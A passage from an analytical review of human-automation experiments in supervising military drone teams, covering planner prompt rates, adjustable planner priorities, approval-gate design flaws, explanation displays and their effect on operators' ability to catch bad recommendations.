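The result for hostile targets is more puzzling, because the collaborators found up to 50% more targets but did not neutralize more hostile ones. Cummings and colleagues write that the ultimate goal was to destroy as many targets as possible, and they treat the number found as a sign of how good the search was. They explain that neutralizing a target followed fixed rules once the operator had labelled it, so people had little to add. That explains why the collaborators were no faster with a given target, but not why finding more targets did not lead to destroying more. The extra targets may have been friendly, or the collaborators may have found them too late in the ten-minute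 mission for the only armed drone to reach them.

The paper nevertheless lists neutralizing hostile targets among the tasks that benefited from collaboration, on the grounds that the person decides whether to fire and the drone holds its position. This is a reasonable argument for dividing the work that way, but the experiment found no difference.

### Nine people against one

The 50% improvement shows what a cooperative operator could add, but an army should not expect it from everyone it trains. It comes from nine people whom the researchers selected after the experiment, partly because they had performed best. If those nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 only matched it, the average improvement for all 31 would be about 15%. The real average could be higher or lower, or even negative, since the researchers say that operators who refuse to work with the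 planner can make the system perform worse.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The obedient operator differed from the collaborators both in never changing a schedule and in never creating a search task. The designers knew that the vehicles searched short-sightedly and relied on the operator's search tasks to correct this. Without those tasks, the planner lacked an input it needed. Cummings and colleagues attribute the gain to changing about 30% of the schedules, but most of it could have come from a few search tasks, created by right-clicking on unsearched parts of the map.

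These explanations lead to different designs. If the search tasks produced the extra targets, the operator's review of each schedule may have added little, and a short program that sent a vehicle to the largest neglected area every minute might have found many of the same targets. If the changes to schedules produced them, the approval gate was worth the time it took. A third set of missions, in which an operator created search tasks but accepted every schedule, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

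Using one person for the baseline is less of a problem than it first appears, because accepting every schedule within half a second is almost automatic, and another person would probably have done it in much the same way. But 27 missions by one person cannot show how much results vary between people in the tasks that still required judgement, such as identifying targets.

The analysis apparently treated the nine people who flew all three missions as 27 different people. Comparing their workload across the missions would normally leave 16 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations available for estimating chance variation), but the paper reports 24, the number for 27 people. This probably matters little for the large difference in targets found, but it could matter for smaller differences between the intervals.

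The collaborators' utilization averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, and did not differ significantly between intervals (p = 0.080). Cummings and colleagues conclude that these operators were not overloaded, since their utilization was well below 70%. But this average excludes the 22 people who did not follow the prompts, many of whom were probably busier.

The lack of a difference is surprising. If the collaborators had spent ten seconds on every prompted review and done the same amount of other work in each mission, their utilization would have been 25 percentage points higher with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. They must have compensated, and may have done so by reviewing schedules faster or spending less time on search tasks at 30 seconds, or by replanning between prompts at 120 seconds. An operator who kept up with frequent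 prompts by checking each schedule less carefully would show no higher utilization, but their approval would be a less reliable check.

The experiment did not measure situational awareness, so it cannot show whether reviewing schedules helped the collaborators follow the mission or distracted them from it. The missions were also short, the enemy could not destroy the four vehicles, and the targets did not try to evade them. Operators had to identify pictures of standard symbols instead of real imagery, which made a wrong label much less likely than in combat.

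Still, the obedient operator is a useful model of complete automation bias. Approving every schedule without reading it did not measurably worsen tracking or reduce the number of hostile targets destroyed, but the team found fewer targets. An operator who relied on the planner would not have known about the missed targets. The performance plot would have been little help, because it compared the team's performance with the planner's predictions for its own plan.

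## OPS-USERS follow-ups: operators set the prompt rate and the planner's priorities

Most operators in the fixed-prompt experiment did not replan at the pace the system set, and about a third were frustrated with the planner, in some cases because its priorities differed from their own. The MIT researchers tested a remedy for each problem. One experiment let operators change how often the system prompted them to replan, and another let them change the planner's objectives.

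### A dial for the prompts

Clare and colleagues added a dial to the map that let the operator set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or switch prompts off. The 29 participants were aged 18 to 31, and about a third had some military experience. All had already used the simulator, either in an earlier experiment or in half an hour of practice just before this one. Each flew three fifteen-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

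Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. Only two people never used it. In missions where operators used it, they changed the setting two or three times on average.

| Starting interval | Operators who left it alone | Median of operators' average settings | Mean final setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 81 seconds |
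| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 94 seconds |

The average settings are weighted by time, so an operator who spent five minutes at 30 seconds and ten minutes at 90 has an average of 70 seconds. The averages exclude missions in which the operator switched prompts off.

Clare and colleagues conclude that the starting value had a framing effect, meaning that operators chose intervals close to the one they were given. Both the average settings (p < 0.001) and the final settings (p = 0.041) differed significantly with the starting value. But these comparisons include the operators who never changed the interval, whose settings therefore stayed at the starting value.

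From the published numbers, the starting value seems to have worked mainly as a default that many operators never changed. Among those who did change it, the mean final setting was about 105 seconds after a 30-second start, 112 after a 45-second start and 83 after a 120-second start. If the starting value had pulled their choices towards it, the 120-second start should have produced the longest intervals, not the shortest. A few people with very long settings could distort these means, but the means fit an earlier conference paper on the experiment by Maere, Clare and Cummings, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which reported that operators favoured particular intervals wherever they started. The designer's choice of starting value still has a lot of influence, since between a quarter and nearly half of the operators kept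 it.

The dial had less effect on what operators did than on when the system prompted them. The starting interval did not significantly affect the average time between actual replans (p = 0.466). These times also varied much less between operators (standard deviations of 6.5 to 13 seconds) than the average dial settings did (56 to 68 seconds). Clare and colleagues write that replan times and dial settings aligned closely, but the correlation was modest (ρ = 0.325). Many operators apparently replanned at their own pace and treated the prompts as suggestions.

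### Effects on the mission and on workload

Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started with prompts every 30 seconds. The number of hostile targets they destroyed was highest when they started with prompts every 45 seconds. All three effects were significant (p < 0.001), but the area searched did not differ significantly (p = 0.214).

It is unclear how the starting interval could have had such large effects, because it did not change how often people replanned on average, and the average dial setting did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Frequent prompts may have hurt performance in the first minutes, before operators turned the dial. The missions also used different scenarios. The researchers considered these similar in difficulty but do not report whether each starting interval was always paired with the same scenario.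 If it was, one harder scenario could have produced the poor results at 30 seconds.

Maere and colleagues report that operators who replanned more destroyed more targets but did worse at tracking them. A new attack task has to wait for the next replan, so frequent replanning sends the armed drone sooner. It may also move vehicles between tasks more often and leave targets unwatched. If so, an operator who picks a comfortable pace is also favouring one of these goals over the other, perhaps without realising it.

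Neither utilization (p = 0.318) nor operators' ratings of their workload and confidence differed with the starting interval. Clare and colleagues take this as evidence that operators used the dial to regulate their workload, because shorter intervals had raised utilization in the fixed-prompt experiment. The comparison is indirect, since nobody flew these missions without a dial. The researchers acknowledge that the dial did not improve performance overall, and they did not measure situational awareness. The case for letting operators set the rate is therefore based mostly on preference and the hope that it would help them avoid overload in harder missions.

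### Changing what the planner values

In the priorities experiment, Clare gave the planner a new scoring formula with five quantities that the operator could switch on or off. With area coverage on, the vehicles swept unsearched ground and neglected both the operator's search tasks and the targets they had already found. The search-task setting sent them to search where the operator asked, and the tracking setting kept them returning to known targets. With hostile destruction on, the planner could assign the armed drone to attack. The fuel setting slowed the vehicles down. At top speed the simulated aircraft flew 60% faster than at cruising speed but burned fuel two and a half times as quickly, which cut their range by about a third.

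In simplified form, the planner's score for a schedule is

score = sum of (weight × value) over the five quantities

A quantity has a weight of 1 when it is on and 0.05 when it is off. The exception is hostile destruction, which has a weight of 0 when it is off so that the planner does not plan attacks the operator has not allowed.

Suppose the planner is comparing three schedules and the operator has created no search tasks. The values below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

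| Schedule | Area | Tracking | Hostile destruction | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Follow | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strike | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With only area coverage on, Sweep scores 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.83. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Priorities switched on | Sweep | Follow | Strike | Planner proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
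| Area | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.44 | Sweep |
| Tracking | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.63 | Follow |
| Tracking, fuel and hostile destruction | 0.64 | 1.42 | 1.82 | Strike |

One click can thus replace the whole proposal, whereas a what-if query forces a single task into it and leaves the planner's values unchanged. Clare expected the one-click change to save operators a series of queries and shorten replanning time.

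The last row also shows that on/off settings cannot rank objectives. Suppose the orders are to track targets first, save fuel second and attack third. With all three switched on, their weights are equal and the planner proposes the strike. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, Follow would score higher, 1.12 to 0.97. Clare allowed only on and off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to where it started. For later work, Clare suggested ranked priorities or settings of high, medium and low.

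### Three groups under constant and changing orders

Clare compared three groups of ten participants. One group could not change the planner's priorities, one could select a single priority, and one could select several. Every participant flew one mission with constant orders to track all targets and destroy the hostile ones, and another in which the orders changed every five minutes.

| Minute | Orders in the changing mission | Attacks |
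|---|---|---|
| 0 | Search as much area as possible; tracking is a low priority | Forbidden |
| 5 | Search the two southern quadrants, then track known targets | Forbidden |
| 10 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets | Allowed |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | Allowed, high priority |

The results below are group averages, with the constant mission first and the changing mission second. Each p-value is from a test for a difference between the groups.

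| Measure | Fixed priorities | Single priority | Multiple priorities | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 61%, 60% | 62%, 61% | 64%, 63% | 0.712 |
| Targets found | 72%, 90% | 87%, 91% | 84%, 89% | 0.165 |
| Time targets were tracked | 90%, 88% | 85%, 85% | 91%, 89% | 0.160 |
| Hostile targets destroyed, of five | 2.7, excluded | 3.5, 3.2 | 3.4, 3.9 | 0.155, 0.111 |
| Utilization | 40%, 45% | 43%, 46% | 39%, 41% | 0.340 |
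| Chat questions answered correctly | 80%, 70% | 75%, 85% | 95%, 95% | 0.046 |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40%, 47% | 63%, 77% | 65%, 90% | 0.006 |

None of the four overall mission results differed significantly between the groups. The time spent in the schedule comparison tool did not differ either (p = 0.150), so Clare's prediction of faster replanning failed.

The single-priority group did better on some measures of speed. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the main order was to search, its members found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, while the other groups found just under six (p = 0.02). Clare suggests that a single priority suits a single goal. But an operator in the multiple-priority group who switched on only area coverage would have had the same planner. The advantage must therefore have come from the priorities people chose, or from chance,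 since the single-priority group did not search significantly more ground in those five minutes.

The multiple-priority group scored higher than the fixed-priority group on both measures of awareness. Clare's explanation is that operators who have to choose priorities keep track of changes in the mission and can better predict what the vehicles will do next. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. Each person was asked two timed chat questions in the changing mission, so scores of 70% and 95% amount to 14 and 19 right answers out of 20.

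Operators who could choose priorities also did better on the side task, but only at two points in the changing mission. The first was the early chat question on which the fixed-priority group lagged. The second was near the end, when the multiple-priority group answered in 6 seconds on average and the fixed-priority group in 11.5 (p = 0.022).

Clare counted about 36 statistical tests. With that many, chance alone would be likely to produce one or two results with p < 0.05. Neither awareness result remains significant under Clare's stricter threshold of 0.0014, and the early chat question is borderline, at p = 0.001. The relabelling results deserve some weight because the gap appeared in both missions, but a larger experiment would have to confirm them.

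Operators were busier in the mission with changing orders than in the other mission, yet they found more targets (p = 0.005) and relabelled more of them correctly (p = 0.013). In the journal version of the study, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues infer that operators were "nowhere near their maximum cognitive capacity". A simpler explanation for the extra targets is that the changing orders began with an instruction to search, and their ban on attacks left the vehicles more time to do so. The targets were also in different places in the two missions, and one layout may have been easier.

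### Confidence without better results

The groups differed most clearly in how operators rated their own performance and their confidence in their plans. On a scale from 1 to 5, the multiple-priority group rated its performance at 3.9 in the constant mission and 3.7 in the changing one, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for the fixed-priority group. The multiple-priority group was also more confident in its plans. According to Clare, both differences remain significant at the stricter threshold. However, this group did not achieve significantly better overall mission results, and its members were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's proposals (p = 0.254).

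The single-priority group gained little confidence. Its members changed priorities 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times in the multiple-priority group, and four of the ten complained in writing that they could select only one. The orders often set several goals at once, so these operators had to keep switching priorities. They did not rate their workload as higher.

The planner was still not easy to understand when operators could choose its priorities. One member of the multiple-priority group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Just over half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks by hand. Nearly all (97%) said they understood the changes in the rules of engagement and how to carry them out, although three operators broke those rules.

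Clare cites an earlier planning experiment by Forest and colleagues that found a similar difference between preference and results. The six participants gave their highest rating to the interface that let them adjust the planner's weights the most. But the best plans, judged on target value and mission time, came from an interface without adjustable weights. The participants had also considered risk and distance, so some of their plans may have been worse only by the researchers' criteria.

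The journal article recommends adjustable priorities partly because they can help build trust, but more trust is not always better. In a later doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) found that people who often played computer games tended to trust the OPS-USERS planner too much. When the researchers primed some of these gamers to trust it less, the system performed 10% better than with gamers primed to trust it more. Adjustable priorities could therefore do harm if they make operators more confident but also lead them to check the planner less. The priorities experiment did not measure how much operators checked.

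### A refusal that changed the label

During the ban on attacks, the fixed-priority group could not stop the planner from scheduling them, so all ten operators used the launch window's flawed refusal button. It was marked "Cancel: Redesignate to Unknown", and many operators never restored the hostile label.

The button combined a decision about the attack with a statement about the target. An operator may refuse because the target is not hostile, because attacks are forbidden for now, or because firing would be unwise, perhaps with a friendly vehicle nearby. Only the first reason justifies relabeling the target. The designers had assumed that orders would always permit destroying hostile targets, so a refusal would usually mean that the label was wrong.

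Relabelling the target did usefully stop the planner from requesting the same attack again, because the planner schedules attacks only on hostile targets. A "No" button would have preserved the label, but the planner might then have repeated the request at every replan until the ban ended. Busy operators could then have started dismissing the window without reading it.

Clare recommended either a label such as "ineligible for destruction" or a reminder that the operator had changed a target from hostile to unknown. The new label would keep the target's identity on the map, but someone would still have to remove it when the orders changed, which is the step many operators missed. A safer design would record the refusal as "hostile, hold fire" with the reason, and show the operator all held targets again when a new order permits attacks. The operator would then decide again about each one,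 since a target may have moved next to something that must not be hit.

The flaw may also have distorted the comparison between the groups. The early chat question that the fixed-priority group answered slowly came just under four minutes into the changing mission, when attacks were forbidden. This was the only group that regularly had launch requests to refuse, so some of the delay may have come from the extra request windows rather than the lack of adjustable priorities. Refused targets also added to the unknown targets on the map, which could have made it harder to tell which one an intelligence message referred to. That cannot explain the whole gap in relabelling, because the gap also appeared in the constant mission, where attacks were allowed throughout.

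The journal article reports that all three groups destroyed similar numbers of hostile targets. It does not mention the flaw or that Clare had excluded the fixed-priority group's results under changing orders.

### Three forbidden attacks

Three operators destroyed a hostile target during the ban, and all three were in the single-priority group. If the three had been distributed at random among the thirty operators, they would all have been in this group about 3% of the time, and in the same group, whichever it was, about 9% of the time. Clare could not tell whether the cause was inexperience, poor training, the design or the constant switching of priorities. The journal article suggests the switching was the more likely cause, since it gave operators more chances to make a mistake.

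A forbidden attack could occur only if hostile destruction was on when the planner made the schedule, the operator accepted that schedule, and the same operator then approved the launch. The system thus had two approval gates between the wrong priority and the launch, and neither stopped these attacks.

The fixed-priority group pressed the cancel button at least 19 times in the changing mission and broke no rules. The other two groups pressed it only once between them, and during the ban they approved at least three launches and refused at most one. The way launch requests arose may explain the difference. Operators who could choose priorities normally saw a request only after they had told the planner to attack, so it looked like the expected result of their own decision. If they had forgotten the ban when choosing the priority, they had probably still forgotten it when the request appeared.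 The fixed-priority operators kept receiving requests they had not asked for, which gave them a reason to think about the orders each time.

Training may have added to this difference. In one version of the test that participants took before flying, the correct answer to the third question was the cancel button for the fixed-priority group and switching on hostile destruction for the other groups.

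Adjustable priorities still prevented most of the unwanted requests without changing any labels. Seventeen of the twenty operators who could adjust priorities obeyed the ban. But operators who receive fewer requests get less practice at refusing them, so they may be less careful in checking the few that get through.

The operator received orders as chat messages, and the planner did not act on them, so the operator had to remember the current rule while choosing priorities, accepting schedules and approving launches. A launch window could display the rule in force and when it took effect, or keep the approval button locked during a ban. A lock would have stopped all three attacks, but it would depend on somebody entering each new order correctly and promptly. Commanders might also want an exception for self-defence.

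The experiment tested only a change from forbidden to permitted attacks. The opposite change is more dangerous, because the vehicles continue with the last schedule the operator approved. If a ban arrived while the armed drone was on its way, the launch window would be the last safeguard against an attack that was permitted when the operator accepted the schedule. The strike missions in MAUVE included orders withdrawn at short notice, and operators sometimes destroyed the target anyway.

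### Outdoor flight tests

The simulator had perfect sensors and no wind. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes outdoor trials of the bidding method that OPS-USERS vehicles use to divide their work. Three quadrotors and one fixed-wing drone supported a resupply mission by a cargo drone. The operator entered and changed tasks, and the drones divided the approved tasks among themselves. Thirteen of the fourteen trials achieved their objectives.

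The trials show that this division of labour can work on real aircraft, but fourteen flights are too few to establish how reliable it is. The result is consistent with a true success rate from about 66% to nearly 100%. The researchers say the system coped with failures mainly because tools monitored the aircraft's health. In *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) also treat vehicle failures and environmental uncertainty as the main lessons of outdoor flights. Operators in the priorities experiment had no failures to deal with, so their utilization of around 40% excludes work that a real crew would have.

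The flights also revealed a problem called churning, in which the drones' task assignments and paths kept changing. The researchers link it to the uncertainties of operating outdoors. Suppose the software estimates that one drone will reach a site in 60 seconds and another in 62. If a gust then delays the first drone by four seconds, the software gives the task to the second. When the wind drops, it may switch the task back. Each switch shortens the estimated arrival time, but both drones lose time turning around.

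This churning would take place without any request for approval, because the operator approves only the task list. An operator watching the map would see drones turn back for no apparent reason and might find it harder to predict where they will be in a minute. Noisy estimates could also cause unnecessary prompts. If a gust pushes a new schedule past the five percent threshold for the replan button, the operator may open the tool and find that the schedule's advantage has already disappeared. A longer prompt interval would reduce these interruptions but would not stop the drones from trading tasks. To stop the trading, the software could reassign a task only when a new bid beats the current one by a clear margin.

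## IMPACT: showing operators why the planner prefers a plan

When OPS-USERS could not fit a task into the schedule, operators had to guess why. IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) can show operators the reasons behind a plan. The US Department of Defense funded this control station for defending a base with a mixed team of vehicles.

The operator gives orders by calling "plays". *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a play as a template for a familiar job, such as reconnaissance of a route with a certain number of aerial and ground vehicles. The operator chooses the play, and the software proposes the vehicles and routes. The operator can also change the software's constraints and ask for more information about its reasons.

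Because the operator calls the play, they are expecting the proposal when it arrives. However, the project also aimed to build software that recommends plays, which would bring back proposals the operator had not asked for. Approving a plan with one click can also commit several vehicles and their routes, so an operator who wants to check the plan has to check all of these together.

### Three levels of explanation

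In 2014, Jessie Chen, who co-wrote the 2010 Army review of supervisory control, and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which describes what such software should tell the operator. The "agent" is the software or robot, and "transparency" is how well the operator can see what it is doing and why. The model's levels correspond to perceiving, comprehending and projecting, the three levels of situational awareness.

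In the table's invented example, an unidentified boat is approaching a harbour and the operator calls a search play. The software recommends sending a drone and offers an uncrewed boat as the alternative.

| Level | What the software shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | The drone will search the harbour mouth |
| 2 | Its reasons and constraints | The drone is three minutes away and the uncrewed boat is five |
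| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | The drone should arrive before the intruder reaches the pier, but fog may affect its camera |

Suppose a message tells the operator that thick fog covers the harbour mouth. With level 1 alone, the operator has to work out whether the fog matters to the plan. Level 2 shows that the software chose the drone for its speed, but not whether it accounted for visibility. Level 3 shows the assumption that the operator should check against the message.

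Chen and colleagues suggested that the software does not always have to provide all three levels, because an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and its expected result. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, found that nobody had tested this. It also found no test of whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of explanations.

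### Plan A or plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students and a simulated version of the planner. In every mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants chose between them, considering the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities as well as the commander's intent. Before each choice, they monitored the vehicles and received four messages, two of which were relevant.

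Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the screen showed only the basic plans. The middle level added the software's reasons in a text box and a pie-like graphic, whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage influenced the recommendation. The highest level also showed uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, along with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

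At each level, plan A was the wrong choice in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. The table shows how often participants accepted plan A when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The figures come from Bhaskara, except those for the lowest level, which are calculated from the reported improvements.

| Explanation | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Wrong plans accepted |
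|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 45% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% |

Showing the reasons increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Also showing uncertainty hardly changed correct acceptances but raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points. Response time and workload did not differ significantly between the levels. Participants trusted the software's decisions more at the highest level than at the lowest, although they also rejected more of its bad advice. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change.

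### Why correct rejections matter most

An approval gate is meant to stop bad plans, and the rate of correct rejections is the share of bad plans it stops. The rate of correct acceptances doesn't measure this, because an operator who approves everything without reading it gets a perfect score. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because always approving plan A would have been right in five of this experiment's eight missions (63%). Participants who saw only the plan were right about 68% of the time, so their judgement added little. Accuracy was about 80% when the display gave reasons and about 86% when it also showed uncertainty.

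Correct rejections still have to be read alongside correct acceptances, since an operator who refuses everything would stop every bad plan. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, combines the two rates into separate measures of skill and bias:

sensitivity = z(correct acceptances) − z(wrong acceptances)

bias = −½ × [z(correct acceptances) + z(wrong acceptances)]

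Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A sensitivity of zero means the operator cannot tell good plans from bad ones, and a negative bias means the operator leans towards accepting. The group averages above give a sensitivity of about 0.8 with the plan only, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty, and a bias of about −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17 respectively. The reasons apparently helped participants tell the plans apart but did not make them less inclined to agree. The information about uncertainty may have done both.

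These rates would probably not carry over to a more reliable planner. If a planner made 1,000 recommendations and ten were wrong, an operator with the best rates in the table would stop about eight of the ten but also refuse about 109 good plans. An operator who kept refusing good plans would probably start accepting more, and would then miss more bad ones. Explanations helped participants who had good reason to expect mistakes, but the experiment does not establish whether explanations would keep an operator checking a planner that is nearly always right.

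### The follow-up and the cost in time

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a somewhat different display. Participants again made better decisions with fuller explanations and did not report significantly more workload, but this time they took longer to respond. The researchers thought the extra information took time to process. The new display also put most of the explanation separately, below the map, so participants may have spent longer looking back and forth.

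Published accounts differ on what the follow-up compared. According to the 2018 article on the transparency model, every participant saw the software's reasons, and the higher levels added predictions and then uncertainty. The summary of the 2020 paper describes a lowest level with only the map and routes, a middle level that added reasons and a highest level that added uncertainty. Only predictions or uncertainty could have produced the improvement if the first account is correct, but the reasons could have produced it if the second is. Bhaskara adds that the display with uncertainty had the lowest usability scores in an early report of the experiment, which lacked full statistics.

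As with the OPS-USERS prompts, extra seconds per plan add up when proposals are frequent. But the extra time could be a good sign if participants spent it checking the plans. Neither experiment can show whether they did, because checking a plan and struggling to read the display both lengthen response time.

### When more detail makes checking worse

An experiment with RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles, suggests that adding a small detail to an explanation can undo the explanation's benefit. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as dense fog ahead, and others saw the reason and the age of the report it came from. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations with the reason alone than in either other condition. Those who also saw the age of the report did not do significantly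 better than those who saw no reason.

The age of a report should be useful, since fog may clear within an hour. But the display did not show participants what to conclude from it, and they may have fallen back on the recommendation. They trusted the software least when they had the reason alone, which is also when they caught the most mistakes, so asking operators which display they trusted would have been a poor way to choose between them.

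Better choices also do not prove that operators understood the mission better. Only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review measured situational awareness. Its participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad, and the researchers paused the simulation to question them. Participants understood the robot's reasons and anticipated its future state best when the display included predictions. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve their awareness further. Because the experiment involved a single robot, it is weak evidence of whether an operator could keep track of several vehicles' reasons and predictions.

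### Explanations that encourage agreement

The gain in correct rejections did not recur in a later series of experiments. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave students a similar choice between two vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, weighted differently in each mission. Factors such as rain could change these values. The software's recommendation was right 80% of the time.

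The basic display showed how much weight the software gave each quantity. The fuller one added graphs of its calculations, including the factors it had considered. Anyone who compared the graph with the map could see when the software had overlooked rain or added the wrong number.

In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised correct acceptances from 88% to 92%. It did not significantly change correct rejections, which were slightly higher with the basic display. Participants' bias towards agreeing grew from −0.30 to −0.48. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the fuller display again raised correct acceptances and did not significantly change correct rejections.

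Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these results with those of four earlier experiments using the same kind of task. Fuller explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad, but also made them more likely to agree with any advice. As a result, participants correctly accepted more good advice but did not reliably reject more bad advice. Despite this, the display would look better in a usability test, because participants also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

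The results may differ from Mercado's because the Australian display did not include information about uncertainty. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with the same kind of task, found that showing the software's confidence did not improve accuracy. Mercado's statements may have worked better because they named what was uncertain, which gave participants something specific to check.

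The kind of mistake may matter too. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, and the software was wrong because it lacked something the participant had been told. In the Australian experiments, the explanation contained the mistake. Participants had about half a minute to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number, and a neat graph may have made the recommendation look well supported. No experiment has compared the two kinds of mistake directly, but operators seem more likely to notice that a planner is missing a fact than that it has miscalculated.

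Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants decide when to see the fuller explanation, hoping that people who asked for it would read it more carefully. Participants asked for it in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and 33 of the 161 never did. Having the choice did not improve decisions.

In the first experiment, participants asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Losing a few dollars is not closely comparable to killing the wrong people, but the result is still a reason not to rely on operators to open the explanation themselves before approving a weapon.

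The recommendation itself may discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose vehicles with and without a recommendation. They chose better and faster with one, but were worse at judging whether the information on the screen was accurate. Removing the recommendation would not solve the problem, because the extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation accompanied it. As a compromise, an approval gate could show the relevant facts first and the recommendation a few seconds later, though these experiments did not test that.

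### Several drones at once

Plan-choice experiments give participants one decision at a time. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied what happens when drones act by themselves and two explanations appear at nearly the same time. The study used recordings, each about 90 seconds long, of simulated rescue searches with four small drones. The drones might fly lower in mist, for example, or start tracking a person, and the screen showed the reason automatically.

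The researchers analysed responses from 78 people recruited online, who each watched one video. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. The online participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX without its physical demand scale.

| What happened in the video | Median workload |
|---|---|
| One drone mistook an object for a person | 66 |
| One drone correctly detected mist | 72.5 |
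| Two drones reported events, one wrongly; short explanations | 86 |
| Two drones reported events, one wrongly; detailed explanations | 84.5 |
| Two drones reported events correctly, and one needed manual control | 74 |

Workload was highest when two events happened together and one drone was wrong. The length of the explanation barely affected the ratings, so the rise from 66 to about 85 does not show that detailed explanations increase workload. Two events alone do not explain the rise either, because the last video also had two and was easier. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest it was easier because viewers did not have to look back and forth between the map and the drones' cameras.

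Longer explanations seemed to reduce awareness. With short explanations, 64% of the online participants followed both events, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Different people watched each video, about sixteen per video on average, so the gap could reflect only two or three people. It is consistent, though, with participants' comments that they had too little time to read everything. When two events happened, only about 20% reported watching the video from both drones involved.

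Participants could also understand what a drone was doing without realizing it was wrong. In the video where a drone mistook an object for a person, 87.5% of the online participants understood that it had started tracking, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the situation correctly. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, but the study does not establish this because every video included some explanation. The study shows that people with drone experience can follow an explanation and still accept a false report.

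Participants in this study did not have to approve anything and could not take control, so their task was closer to watching a human-on-the-loop system than to operating an approval gate. The study's lesson for gates is mainly about timing. In the IMPACT experiments, participants could read the reasons for a plan while no other plan was waiting. If two plans arrive together, reading a long explanation of one leaves less time for the other. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend keeping explanations short when events coincide and giving the most detail on uncertain actions that could endanger the mission. That seems sensible, provided the software can detect when it is uncertain, because a drone that is wrong but rates its confidence as high would get the shortest explanation.

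### Language-model assistants

Researchers are building assistants that let operators give drones orders in ordinary language. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), for example, turns one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. This could make a play much more flexible, because the operator would not need a ready-made template. The operator would then also have to check whether the software understood the instruction.

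So far, the user studies mostly measure workload and opinions. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm with the help of a language model while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin response. Signs of stress were low when the swarm could carry out tasks without help, but rose when part of a plan failed and the volunteer had to consult the model again. An assistant may therefore reduce effort on routine orders but leave the operator with the most stressful part of the work.

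*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) found that participants rated their workload lower when they had an AI assistant for a drone triage task, and they rated their trust in it highly, mostly between 4 and 5. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people who worked with drones or robots watched recordings of the same tasks done with different control methods and said which methods they preferred. Of the three language-model systems, the paper's own was the favourite, but it responded more slowly than direct manual control. Neither study shows whether people would notice a wrong plan, and the RoboLeader experiment is a reason not to treat high trust as evidence that they would.

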